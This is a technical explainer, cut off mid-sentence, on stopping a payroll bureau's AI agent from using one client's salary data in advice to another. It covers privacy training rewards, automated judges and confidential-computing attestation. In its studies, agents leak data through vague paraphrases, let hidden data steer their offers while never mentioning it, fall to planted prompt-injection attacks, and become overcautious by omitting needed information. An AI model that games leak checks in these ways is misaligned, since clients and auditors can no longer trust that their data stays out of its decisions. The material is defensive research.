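A purpose check depends on an honest declaration of purpose. Byun and Li considered three ways to obtain one. The user can state the purpose, but Byun and Li acknowledge that this requires complete trust in users. The contractor can register a purpose for each program, but this fails when one program does many jobs, as an agent does. Or the system can infer the purpose from the circumstances, which is hard to do accurately. They let users state a purpose, then check that the user's role is allowed to claim it, and they can limit that permission to certain hours. A payroll agent whose role covers work for both A and B could still claim to be running B's payroll while it works for A.

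Permits move the problem to the client, because the permit software trusts the user's message and the user here is A, which has the most to gain from B's data. If A's manager writes "check what this person earns at B", a permit that matches the request will cover B's payroll. Only the standing permissions would then keep the agent out, so B's limits have to be included in them, where no request can widen them.

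The bureau can also declare the purpose itself, rather than leaving that to the model or A. Its scheduling software has the job recorded as "advice to A" and can attach that purpose to every query, just as it can attach the client's identity. The bureau still has an interest in pleasing A, but to declare a false purpose it would have to misdescribe the job in its own records, and an auditor could find that.

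### When everything carries a label

Label creep is far worse in an agent than in a database, because cautious systems such as the LLMbda calculus put a conversation's labels on everything the model writes in it. If the agent runs client B's payroll and then reads client A's pay bands in the same context window, even a simple greeting it writes afterwards carries both labels. If A and B haven't agreed on a shared purpose, the agent isn't allowed to send that greeting to anyone.

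The bureau could ask a person to remove labels, as Meta does. That works for "Good morning" but not for "offer 62,000", because the reviewer can't tell from the message whether B's payroll affected the number.

It is better to keep the labelled text out of the main window. Staab and colleagues mention two research systems, FIDES and CaMeL, that control how data flows inside an agent. An agent can also pass a file from one tool to another by name without reading it, or have a separate model read the file and return only a short answer in a fixed form. For example, the main agent needs only a yes or no to learn whether B's pay run has finished, and that answer reveals almost nothing about anyone's pay.

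Several short answers can together reveal a precise figure. If the agent may ask whether the engineer earns more than a given amount, it can determine a salary between 0 and 100,000 to within 100 by asking ten yes-or-no questions. The bureau therefore has to limit both which questions the agent may ask and the form of the answers.

### After the agent has read the figure

Most of these checks control what the agent may see or send, not how it uses what it has already read. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that informs a decision from information that grants authority. This helps when a document contains an instruction to export every record, but not when the agent reads a salary figure, which contains no instructions but makes one recommendation look better than another.

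A purpose label on the P45 would help with part of the problem. If A asks about a pay rise in a new session, the software can withhold the P45 because it is labelled for tax only. But if the agent has just used the P45 to set up the engineer's tax, the figure is already in its context window. A sequence rule could then require a new window whenever the purpose changes, which is easy for an agent to do.

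Some requests require the figure for a proper purpose but also create an opportunity to misuse it. Suppose A asks what pay rise to offer and how much extra the engineer would take home this year. British payroll tax normally depends on earnings since the start of the tax year, so the agent needs the P45 to work out the take-home amount. The bureau could make the agent settle on a rise before it opens the P45, but this would protect only the first suggestion. If A says the take-home amount looks too low and asks for another suggestion, the agent will already have seen B's figure.

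## Training agents to use data only for the assigned task

If the agent has already read B's figure for a proper reason, the contractor could still train the model to leave that figure out of later advice. Since 2025, researchers have tried several training methods with roughly this aim, mostly on small open-weight models.

### Rewarding required items and penalising restricted ones

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) introduced one of the simplest methods, CI-RL, in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

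The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains how the researchers made the training examples. They started from a randomly chosen setting, such as an email in health care, and a transmission principle (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 added a task, a sender, a recipient, a list of items the task requires and a list of items the principle restricts. It then turned these details into a realistic request that mixed both kinds of item without labelling them. The researchers trained on 590 examples, used 66 to choose the best version of each model, and tested on 73.

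At the payroll bureau, an example might ask the agent to write A a recommendation for the engineer's job offer. The required items could be the job title, A's pay band, the start date and A's bonus policy. The restricted items could be the engineer's salary at B and the month in which B pays retention bonuses. A program searches the final answer for keywords from both lists and calculates

```
reward = (required items present / all required items)
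         − (restricted items present / all restricted items)
```

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The table scores four possible answers to A:

| Answer | Required items | Restricted items | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 62,000; B pays 61,000 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Offer 62,000, chosen because of B's record but with no mention of B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 | +0.9 |
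| Offer 58,000, chosen from A's pay bands alone | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Refusal to help | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 | −1.5 |

The last column comes from GRPO, the training algorithm. It takes a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward (0.625 here) from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.41). The update then maximises

```
average of min( ρ·g, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·g )  −  β · KL
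```

where g is the number in the last column and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. A positive g makes an answer more likely and a negative g makes it less likely. The clip removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too far in one update. KL measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving.

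After training, 48% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's test answers included every required item and no restricted ones, up from 30%. For a Mistral model of the same size, the share rose from 24% to 73%.

CI-RL's lists can depend on the task. The bureau could restrict 61,000 for the task of preparing A's job offer and require it for B's payslip. A model trained on both kinds of example couldn't succeed by treating every salary as secret. But the second and third answers in the table get the same reward, because the program checks only which items appear in the answer, not how the agent chose the offer.

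### Scores that are harder to fool

An agent could also avoid CI-RL's penalty by telling A that B pays "just over 60,000", which contains no restricted keyword. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, used a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer reveals each protected fact. They also stopped agents from making up for a leak by being more helpful:

```
any leak:   reward = −min( √L + H² + b₁, 1 )
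no leak:    reward = b₂ + (1 − b₂) · H²
```

L is the share of protected facts revealed, H is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. If b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 0.3, an answer that reveals one of B's two facts scores −0.82 if it is barely helpful (H = ⅓) and −1 if it is fully helpful. A fully helpful answer that reveals neither fact scores 1, and a refusal scores 0.3.

In PrivAct, one agent drafts an answer, a second criticises it and a third revises it. Each agent produces four versions from every input, which gives 64 final answers per task. A criticism's score is the average score of the revisions that follow it. Cheng and colleagues paired responses that scored at least 0.5 with responses that scored below 0.5. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The training tasks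 were 394 of the 493 scenarios in PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's final action reveals sensitive information. These tasks yielded roughly 7,500 to 12,600 pairs, depending on the settings.

The constant b₂ has a large effect because it determines which answers count as preferred. A leak-free answer with H = ⅓ scores 0.38 when b₂ is 0.3, so the model learns to avoid it, but the same answer scores 0.51 when b₂ is 0.45, so the model learns to prefer it to leaking. As b₂ rose from 0 to 0.45, a Llama model's average leakage fell from 12% to 6%, and its helpfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

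GPT-4 wrote CI-RL's lists, and PrivAct took its lists from a benchmark. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used human judgments instead in *PrivacyAlign*. They created 1,350 fictional scenarios in which agents had leaked information, and kept 1,150 of them for training. For each scenario, at least two people compared a pair of agent responses, marked leaks and omissions, chose the better response and explained why. In total, 599 people supplied 3,516 judgments.

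During training, the model writes four new answers to each task. A judge compares every pair of answers after reading what people wrote about the two original responses. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others on a scale from −2 to 2. The model could score well on privacy by writing almost nothing, so Tamber and colleagues subtract up to 4 points from answers less than half as long as the original responses.

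Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured leaks by what another party could work out. They trained models on 8,161 of 10,298 invented examples, many involving negotiation. A second language model plays the opponent. It never sees the private record, but reads the conversation and the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct private facts. A judge compares its guesses with the record and gives more weight to serious leaks. The reward is

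```
reward = U − 0.5 · L
```

where U is progress on the task and L is the weighted share of private information recovered. Suppose the bureau gives B's salary a weight of 3 and its bonus month a weight of 1. If the agent writes that 62,000 is "a little above present pay" and the judge rates the opponent's estimate of that pay at 0.67, then L is 3 × 0.67 / 4, or about 0.5. An otherwise perfect answer would score 0.75. The guessing step seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues had a judge compare replies directly with the list of secrets, the trained model's leakage was 23 percentage points higher.

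### Training compared with a prompt

The table gives one model from each study. The prompts told the model to protect private information or to reason about what it should share.

| Method and model | Leakage before training | With a prompt only | After training | Task performance, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI-RL, Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 45% | 34% | Helpfulness 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 out of 3 |
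| PrivAct, Mistral 7B | 20% | 17% | 11% | Helpfulness 0.84, 0.83, 0.86 out of 1 |
| PrivacyAlign, Qwen3 8B | 75% | 71% | 41% | Answers with an omission 41%, 41%, 49% |
| Loyal Agents, Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 19% | 6% | Progress on the task 58%, 62%, 63% |

The tests and definitions of leakage differ from row to row. The first row, from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, shows how CI-RL transferred to PrivacyLens, a test it was not trained on. Training did not help Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, where it leaked in 18.2% of cases before training and 18.5% after. PrivAct's gain was also smaller for some models. Qwen3 4B leaked 12% of the time whether Cheng and colleagues trained it or only added a prompt.

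The 12-percentage-point improvement that Cheng and colleagues report for PrivAct in their abstract is relative to another privacy system, not the untrained model. The Mistral model still leaked in at least one of ten attempts on 46% of the test scenarios, down from 58%.

PrivAct's other transfer results were mixed. On ConfAIde, a benchmark that includes a test of whether a model keeps one person's secret from another, the Mistral model's error rate fell from 95% to 80–84%. The other models changed by only a few points, and some got worse. Tamber and colleagues report that their models leaked less and were more helpful on two outside benchmarks. The models in *Loyal Agents* kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage when a different language model played the opponent. On an outside test of loyalty in conversations with several parties, the trained Qwen3 4B model's rate of harmful failures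 fell from 42% to 12%, but its leakage fell only from 12% to 10%.

Choosing a stronger model may help the bureau more than training a small one. On PrivacyAlign, GPT-5.5 with a privacy prompt leaked in 14.5% of its answers, and 71% of its answers had neither a leak nor an omission. The best small model, after training and with the same prompt, leaked in 18% of its answers, and only 34% had neither problem. Microsoft also describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes a model list each information flow and decide whether to allow it. It cut GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33% to 8% without training.

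These four training studies tested models with at most 14 billion weights, so they don't show how much training would add to a much stronger model. Training and prompting can also work together. The PrivacyAlign model in the table leaked in 37% of its answers when it also had the privacy prompt. But Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a benchmark study in which models given privacy prompts tended to share everything or nothing.

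### Silence about B, with the same offer

All four methods score what a reader can find in the agent's answer. An agent trained by any of them could stop mentioning B and still use B's salary of 61,000 to arrive at an offer of 62,000. PrivAct's judge would find no protected fact in "offer 62,000". The opponent in *Loyal Agents* might find nothing either, since many salaries at B could lead to the same offer.

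The definition of loyalty in *Loyal Agents* allows the agent to use private information internally, as long as doing so doesn't give the opponent an advantage. This makes sense when the information belongs to the client the agent is serving. A buyer's agent, for example, should take the buyer's budget into account when negotiating, without revealing it. But if an agent working for client A treated client B's payroll as part of what it knows on A's behalf, loyalty to A would be a reason to use it.

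In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure during training. Their agent shopped for a user whose message included private details the purchase didn't require, and the store's assistant asked about the user. To measure what the store could learn, they gave another model the store's view and two versions of the private details, and asked it which was true. They trained a version of the agent with a penalty for mentioning private details.

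By step 16 of training, the agent mentioned such details in only 2% of sessions, but what the store could see still revealed them. This stopped only after step 21, when the agent no longer answered the store's assistant. In tests before training, the agent had often replaced a fact with a vaguer phrase. For example, after a user described a spouse's gender transition, it said that the customer was "going through a personal transition".

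Most of this leakage was in the agent's messages, so the experiment is stronger evidence about hints than about decisions. The evidence about decisions comes from Shahriar and colleagues, whose agents often revealed a secret through the option they chose. Together, the two studies suggest that rewarding an agent for not mentioning B would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Rewarding a decision that stays the same

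A better reward would penalise the agent when its answer to A changes with B's record. The bureau could take a task for A and make two copies that differ only in B's record, which shows 61,000 in one and 57,000 in the other. It would run the agent several times on each copy and penalise any answer that indicates which version of B's record the agent saw.

He and colleagues do this for the shopping agent's private details, in a method called TWAIN. Its reward is

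```
reward = task success − λ · clip(ℓ, 0, κ)
ℓ = log P(answer | true record) − log P(answer | changed record)
```

with one penalty for each party that shouldn't learn the private details. In the main experiment, λ is 0.5 and κ, the largest value of ℓ that counts, is 3.

Suppose again that the bureau's agent offers 62,000 in 70% of runs when B pays 61,000 and in 40% when B pays 57,000. It offers 58,000 in the remaining runs. In the 61,000 copy, an offer of 62,000 has ℓ = log(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, and a penalty of 0.28. An offer of 58,000 has no penalty. In the 57,000 copy, an offer of 58,000 has ℓ = log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and a penalty of 0.35. These penalties make the agent's answers on the two copies more alike, and they disappear once B's record no longer affects the offer.

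He and colleagues can't calculate these probabilities directly for a shopping session, so they give a model the store's view and both sets of private details, and it estimates which set is true. They present the two sets in both orders and subtract the estimate the model produces when given no activity. GRPO then compares runs from both copies as one group.

They trained Qwen3 8B on 200 shopping tasks and tested it on 128 others. The table shows the harder version of the test, where the agent often had to talk to the store's assistant to find the right product. An observer score of 0 means the observer did no better than chance, and 100 means it was always right.

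| Agent | Observer's score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81 | 59% |
| With a privacy prompt | 79 | 62% |
| Trained for task success only | 91 | 88% |
| Trained to avoid mentions | 51 | 90% |
| TWAIN | 3 | 84% |

TWAIN had less effect when the agent had to write a message to a person. The observer's score fell from 59 to 19, and helpfulness fell from 2.75 to 2.60 out of 3. Training for success alone made the agent reveal more in this setting, though not in the study's two easier settings. Because He and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, in simulated settings, the exact differences are uncertain.

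TWAIN comes close to training against influence, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an agent to keep its advice to one client unchanged when another client's data changes. The bureau's case would also be harder than the shopping agent's, because B's salary would help A make the lowest offer the engineer will accept, whereas the shopping agent's private details were useless for its task. If the bureau counted every accepted offer as a success, it would reward the agent for using B's record. It would have to judge the offer only by A's request, A's pay bands and any public salary data.

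*Loyal Agents* has a second, similar reward. Huang and colleagues give the agent misleading material, such as invented endorsements, and work out in advance which option the proper evidence supports. A correct choice with well-supported reasons scores 1, and a wrong choice scores −0.5 or less. Training raised the share of correct choices from 59% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 80% for Marin 8B.

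The bureau could treat B's record as the excluded evidence and 58,000 as the correct answer, but it would need a correct answer for every training task. The score for reasons would not help much. The judge checks whether evidence supports each stated reason, so "62,000 is within A's pay band" would pass even if the agent chose 62,000 because of B's record.

The simplest method is to have the model answer A without B's record, then train it to give the same answer when the record is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used this method, called consistency training, to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to irrelevant cues such as a user's stated opinion. However, if the bureau trained the model to copy the whole answer, it might also teach the model not to mention having seen B's record, which an auditor would want to know. *Consistency Training while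 Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) instead trains the model only to show a given behavior equally often with and without the cue. On new kinds of cue, this reduced the influence of users' opinions about as well as copying the whole answer did, and it largely preserved the model's tendency to mention those opinions.

### Using the data when it is allowed

Twin copies and consistency training both teach the agent to ignore part of its input. But the bureau needs an agent that ignores B's record only in tasks that don't call for it. In the agreed salary survey, B's payroll is supposed to change the result.

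Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train for this distinction with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained the model to respond consistently only to pairs where it should not. Differences in response quality shrank, and the model still adapted its answers when race or gender was relevant.

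The bureau would have to change their main method, which matches the average quality score of the answers to the two prompts so that harmless differences in wording aren't penalized. Offers of 58,000 and 62,000 might both get a high quality score, in which case matching the scores would leave B's influence untouched. The bureau would have to compare the offers themselves.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report less encouraging results in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They tested four kinds of consistency training on two small models, using multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. All four made the models follow the trained kind of hint less often, but none taught them to tell when a hint was right. Making one method's targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the improvement.

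The effect also depended on the hint's position. It was usually large when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, and much smaller when it came after. So an agent trained with B's record at the start of the context window might still be influenced by a P45 it opens halfway through a task. The training examples should vary where B's data appears, and include both the survey and the job offer.

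### Too much restraint

An agent can avoid leaks by doing less of its job. Tamber and colleagues also trained models with CI-RL and found that the models leaked less largely because they left out information the task needed. The share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked information fell from 75% to 43%, but the share that omitted needed information rose from 41% to 54%. When trained with the team's own reward, which penalizes short answers, the same model still left something out in 49% of answers.

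People judged omissions from the two responses, not from all the data the agent had retrieved, so these figures are rough. But an agent that leaves the bonus policy out of half its job offers would be of little use to A.

Filtering what the agent sees can also make it complete fewer tasks. In the harder shopping test, AirGapAgent, which removes details it considers unnecessary before the agent starts, almost eliminated leakage but cut completed tasks from 59% to 35%. TWAIN completed far more because its reward still included the task. However, it told the store only 52% of the user's actual requirements, compared with 64% for the untrained agent, and a buyer with unusual needs might notice the difference.

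An overly restrained agent at the bureau might refuse to read B's payroll during B's own pay run, or refuse to use the P45 for tax. A test that measured only leaks would count both refusals as successes. The bureau should test the trained agent on jobs that require the same salary figures it must ignore on other jobs, and count unfinished jobs as well as breaches.

### Errors by automated judges

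Most of these methods depend on a language model as a judge to score answers, and training can amplify the judge's mistakes. If the judge fails to flag "just over 60,000", the agent gets a high reward for writing it and will write it more often.

The measured leakage rate can also depend on which model judges the answers. In PrivAct's tests, a small Mistral model flagged leaks in 9.7% of the untrained Llama 8B's answers, while GPT-4o flagged them in 13.5%. For the most cautious trained version, the figures were 6.3% and 9.9%. The rate fell with training under both judges, but the bureau couldn't treat either judge's figures as the true leakage rate.

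Tamber and colleagues found that judges agreed more when they could read people's explanations. Average agreement on leaks among four judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tried a judge that learned from people's preferences and leak labels but not from their omission labels. One model leaked slightly less when trained with this judge than with the main method, but it left out necessary information in 62% of answers instead of 51%.

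The bureau may not need a judge to detect influence on a salary offer, because it can count how often the agent offers 58,000 or 62,000 with each version of B's record. It still needs a judge for the surrounding text, where the agent could hint at B's figure without changing the offer. Finding no hint doesn't prove there is none, so He and colleagues also trained a new observer on each agent's outputs. It scored 86 against the untrained agent and 0.2 against TWAIN.

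### Clients who give conflicting instructions

Suppose A's manager tells the agent to use "everything you know about the market", but B's contract allows the agent to use B's payroll data only to pay B's staff. Huang and colleagues treat the agent as working for one principal against an outsider, whereas the bureau's agent works for both A and B. The other three training methods weren't designed for this conflict either.

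A can't authorise a use of B's data, so the rule for this case is fairly clear. The bureau could include A's request in training and favour an answer that works from A's pay bands and says that other clients' records are unavailable. The rule is less clear when B contradicts itself, for example if its contract allows pay research but B later emails that the data is "for payroll only". The agent should follow the narrower instruction until someone at B clarifies it. To teach this, a person has to write examples that show which instruction takes priority, because a reward based on lists of allowed and restricted items doesn't specify how to resolve a conflict between them.

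Yi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, studied instructions that leave the right decision unclear. They used models' explanations of their decisions to find what was ambiguous, then added the missing context. This improved precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. The bureau could use the same approach to have its agent ask a specific question of B rather than A, since A can't say what B meant.

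People also disagree about what counts as a leak. In PrivacyAlign, two people judging the same response agreed about 78% of the time. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that combining such judgments into one reward can hide legitimate differences. A contractor whose clients want different levels of secrecy would have the same problem if it trained one model on their average preference.

The dissertation on CI-RL suggests adding constraints for each client to the reward, or giving the agent each client's policy when it starts work. The second option suits the bureau better, because B can change its contract in a day and the bureau can't retrain the model each time it does. Training could teach the agent to follow whatever limits are attached to each client's data, while labels and standing permissions would specify the current limits.

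A bureau that rents a closed model may not be able to train it. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* describes an alternative in which a separate model guides the agent during the task. In simulations, the system preserved privacy 94% of the time and scored 81% for helpfulness. The bureau could train a small model for this role, but the agent would receive the guidance as text and could still let B's figure influence the offer.

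## Confidential computing and proof of which code ran

Access rules, purpose labels and a well-trained agent all run on the bureau's systems, so B has to trust the bureau that they are in place. Confidential computing gives B some evidence it can check itself. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running there. If B encrypts its payroll data, it can withhold the key until it has checked the attestation.

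*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the available hardware. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a larger one. None of these covers the graphics chips (GPUs) that run large models, so Nvidia's H100 adds protection for its own memory.

### From measured code to a released key

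The process has four steps:

1. The computer loads a program into the protected area, and the hardware "measures" it by computing a hash. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, with a key the operator is not supposed to be able to extract.
3. The client's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published build. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can work out what the measurement should be.
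4. If both checks pass, the client's software sends its data, or the key to data it has already sent.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) adds two checks to the third step. The client's device confirms that the program started with valid settings and that the encryption keys the device is about to use came from the protected area. Without the second check, the bureau could forward a genuine attestation from one machine and receive B's data on another.

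An attestation can also cover a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, have the hardware sign two hashes together:

```
m = Hash(program)
d = Hash(input, output)
attestation = Sign(m, d)
```

Anyone who has the program, the input and the output can recompute both hashes. In tests, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the program, a byte of the attestation or the text of the answer, and verification failed every time.

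### Tying data to an approved program

B may send its payroll weeks before a salary survey runs, when there is no survey program to check yet. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that Google has deployed. A key management service runs in its own trusted execution environment, and the client's device checks that service once. The device then encrypts its data and attaches an access policy listing the programs that may process the data. The service gives the decryption key only to a program whose measurement matches the policy.

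Both the service's code and the policy have to appear in a public log, so that the operator can't show different clients different rules. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which the policy contains the full text of the approved program as well as the measurements of the software that runs it.

For the salary survey, B's policy might look like this:

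```
data:          B's payroll file for 2026
program:       pay survey, version 3 (source code attached)
run by:        software with measurements 7c41... and e09b...
may release:   average pay by grade, from at least 20 firms,
               with noise at ε = 1
uses:          1
key expires:   after 30 days
```

If the agent working for A asks for the key to this file, the service refuses because the agent's measurement isn't in the policy. What A asked for and how the agent describes its task make no difference. Under a key-release rule, the permitted purpose is whatever the approved program does, so the rule, unlike Byun and Li's purpose check, doesn't depend on an honest declaration.

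The service also has to count uses, or the bureau could run the survey a hundred times and average away the noise. Cheu and colleagues keep the count in the same store as the keys, so an operator who wipes the count also loses the keys. Restarting after a crash can also produce extra results. Daly and colleagues give the example of a training program that releases a result every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after round 200 or later. Restarting earlier would give the operator a second noisy result from the same data. The service also deletes keys after a set time, but clients can't verify this.

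These protections cover only the copy of the payroll that B sends under the policy. The bureau also needs B's payroll to pay B's staff. If it keeps a readable copy for that job, its agent can open that copy while working for A, however secure the survey is. To prevent this, the payroll program would need its own protected area and key-release rule.

Companies sell services along these lines as "data clean rooms". Several firms contribute data, only agreed queries run, and only approved results come out. Some clean rooms lack attestation, so the firms still rely on the operator's software and contract. An attested clean room would also suit hospitals that pool patient records for the comparisons HIPAA permits.

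### Why a minimum number of firms is not enough

Requiring at least 20 firms in the survey can fail to protect a firm's data, because the program can't check whether the firms are real. Suppose the bureau enters 19 invented firms that each pay engineers 50,000, and B is the twentieth. If the survey reports an average of 50,550, the bureau can calculate that B pays 20 × 50,550 − 19 × 50,000 = 61,000. Cheu and colleagues therefore consider a minimum count appropriate only where clients already trust the operator.

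Differential privacy, which can limit how much one contribution changes a trained model, can do the same for a published average. The survey program forces each firm's figure into a fixed range, say 40,000 to 80,000, and adds random noise to the average. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the average size of the error is:

```
error = (80,000 − 40,000) / (number of firms × ε)
```

| Firms | Average error at ε = 1 | Average error at ε = 0.1 |
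|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

With 20 firms and ε at 1, the bureau's trick no longer works well. To isolate B's figure, the bureau has to multiply the average by 20, which also raises the error from 2,000 to 40,000, as wide as the whole permitted range. But an average that is typically off by 2,000 is also of limited use to an honest firm choosing between 58,000 and 62,000, and a survey of A, B and C alone would be useless.

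Differential privacy also limits influence. Whatever an agent does with the noisy average, B's payroll can't affect its behaviour by more than the same bound, provided the agent has no other access to B's data. Suppose the agent would offer 62,000 in 40% of runs if B's payroll were different. B's real payroll can raise that share to at most the smaller of

```
0.4 × e^ε    and    1 − 0.6 × e^(−ε)
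```

which is 78% when ε is 1 and 44% when ε is 0.1. This is a worst case, and the actual shift would usually be much smaller. Still, ε at 1 permits quite a large effect on a single offer, so a firm that cares about influence should ask for a lower ε and a survey with more contributors.

The fixed range can itself leak information if the program derives it from the data. Cheu and colleagues set such limits at about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. They show that an attacker who fabricates 99 contributions can place the one real person exactly at that percentile, so that the limit reveals the person's value. Their system avoids this by estimating the percentile with differential privacy on a separate random share of the data. The system protects each upload separately, so B would have to send its payroll as a single upload to get the full protection.

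Such a survey can use a language model. Google's system uses one to sort transcripts of recordings by topic, then counts the topics. The model processes one upload at a time, and the software resets it after each one so that nothing carries over. Even if someone wrote a prompt to single out one person's transcript, the noise would hide the result, so the access policy doesn't need to specify the prompt or the model. The bureau could likewise use a model to match each firm's job titles to the survey's grades, without anyone having to show that the model behaved well.

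### Systems in use

Google's keyboard app uses the newer version of this system to train small language models. For a Japanese model, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The previous system reached only 8.5 million devices in 38 days. An English model needed a privacy budget about a third as large as its predecessor's, with no significant loss in typing speed. But the largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters, far fewer than a model that could run an agent. According to slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference, the analytics system ran only on ordinary processors, with a 4-billion-parameter model and batches of up to about 100,000 inputs.

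Google and Apple have also built systems that answer users' requests with much larger models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service for its Gemini models that discards a user's data when the session ends. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs and had an outside firm audit the design. As of November 2025, outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to let them.

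Apple launched Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware. Apple promises to publish every program for inspection, and its devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a technical report on its research into confidential inference with trusted virtual machines, but did not launch a service with it. Jin and colleagues cite the report as an example of using confidential computing hardware to keep prompts and model weights secret.

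These services are designed to keep the operator from seeing a user's data. If the bureau rented a model, they would keep the model company from reading B's payroll, but they would not stop the bureau's own agent from sending B's payroll to the model as part of a question about A's job offer.

### Agents from several parties on one machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system that comes closer to the bureau's situation. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, each in its own sandbox, and treats them all as untrusted. An agent can't use the network directly. When it tries to call a tool or another agent, software outside the sandbox checks the call against a written policy and records it in a log that no one can alter undetected. The attestation covers the agent's code, its model and any adapters, so a client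 can check the whole combination.

The bureau could give A's agent a policy that permits only tools for A's files and attach the policy to the attested result. An auditor could then check that the policy was in force and that A's agent called no tools for B's payroll.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies by planting malicious instructions in an agent's context. Without policies, the attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time, depending on the type. With policies, none succeeded, although blocking one type depended on the user refusing to approve the action. The planted instructions still made the agents less accurate. The best model chose the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal use, 71% under attack without policies and 81% under attack with them.

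The system that Bodea and colleagues tested did not yet include the secure start-up procedure or the hardware privilege levels that separate agents from the software supervising them. They estimate that the privilege levels would add almost no delay, but nobody has tested how well the finished system keeps agents apart.

In a May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues find strong evidence for protecting single model calls and much less for protecting the rest of an agent. Of the seven systems they compare in detail, two directly protect tool calls and only one directly protects memory. They report that no deployed system protects the long-term document stores that agents search, which is where B's payroll would be.

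Chains of agents are also an unsolved problem. If B's software verifies the lead agent, and the lead agent verifies a sub-agent on another machine, there is no established way to determine when B can rely on the sub-agent's work. Even if every agent in the chain runs approved code, the agents may pass along B's restriction only as a sentence in a prompt, which any of them can drop or misread.

### The cost in speed

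| What the researchers measured | Compared with | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on Nvidia H100 chips, reported by Forough and colleagues | The same chips without protection | 4–8% less work per second |
| Web tasks in Omega | Ordinary virtual machines | 7% more time per step |
| Web tasks in Omega | Containers, a lighter form of separation | 36% more time per step |
| A chatbot and its safety filter, tested by Jin and colleagues | The same software without protection | 25–38% more time |

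Attestation also adds delay. In Omega, attesting the platform took about 8 seconds and attesting the model took 16, but the system can reuse those results, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for each new request and answer. Jin and colleagues needed a server that cost 18 times as much per hour as the cheapest one that could run their agent, though both cost under 20 cents an hour. A payroll bureau could probably accept any of these delays and costs. The main alternatives compute directly on encrypted data or split the data among several parties, and Forough and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary processing.

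### What the proof leaves out

An attestation shows which program ran, so a key-release rule is only as narrow as the program it approves. The survey program might be a hundred lines long, and B's lawyer could hire someone to read it and confirm that it releases only noisy averages. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) stresses that access policies must stay simple enough for outside researchers to understand, which becomes harder as programs grow. Even in Google's system, the hardware doesn't check that a program's results are anonymous. The program's author has to ensure this, and outsiders have to read the code to check it.

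Nobody can read a general-purpose model in this way. Its hash identifies billions of weights, but a model with those weights can produce an offer based on A's pay bands or one based on B's payroll. If B approves a program that loads its payroll into an agent's context window and lets the agent answer questions, the attestation will be valid whichever offer the agent makes. Forough and colleagues write that a protected area will faithfully execute flawed behaviour.

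The obvious response is to surround the agent with a simpler program that checks its work, and attest that program. Jin and colleagues built this. Their attested program contains a public safety filter, or guardrail, and loads the developer's private agent afterwards. A user can verify that the filter ran without learning how the agent works. But the proof doesn't cover:

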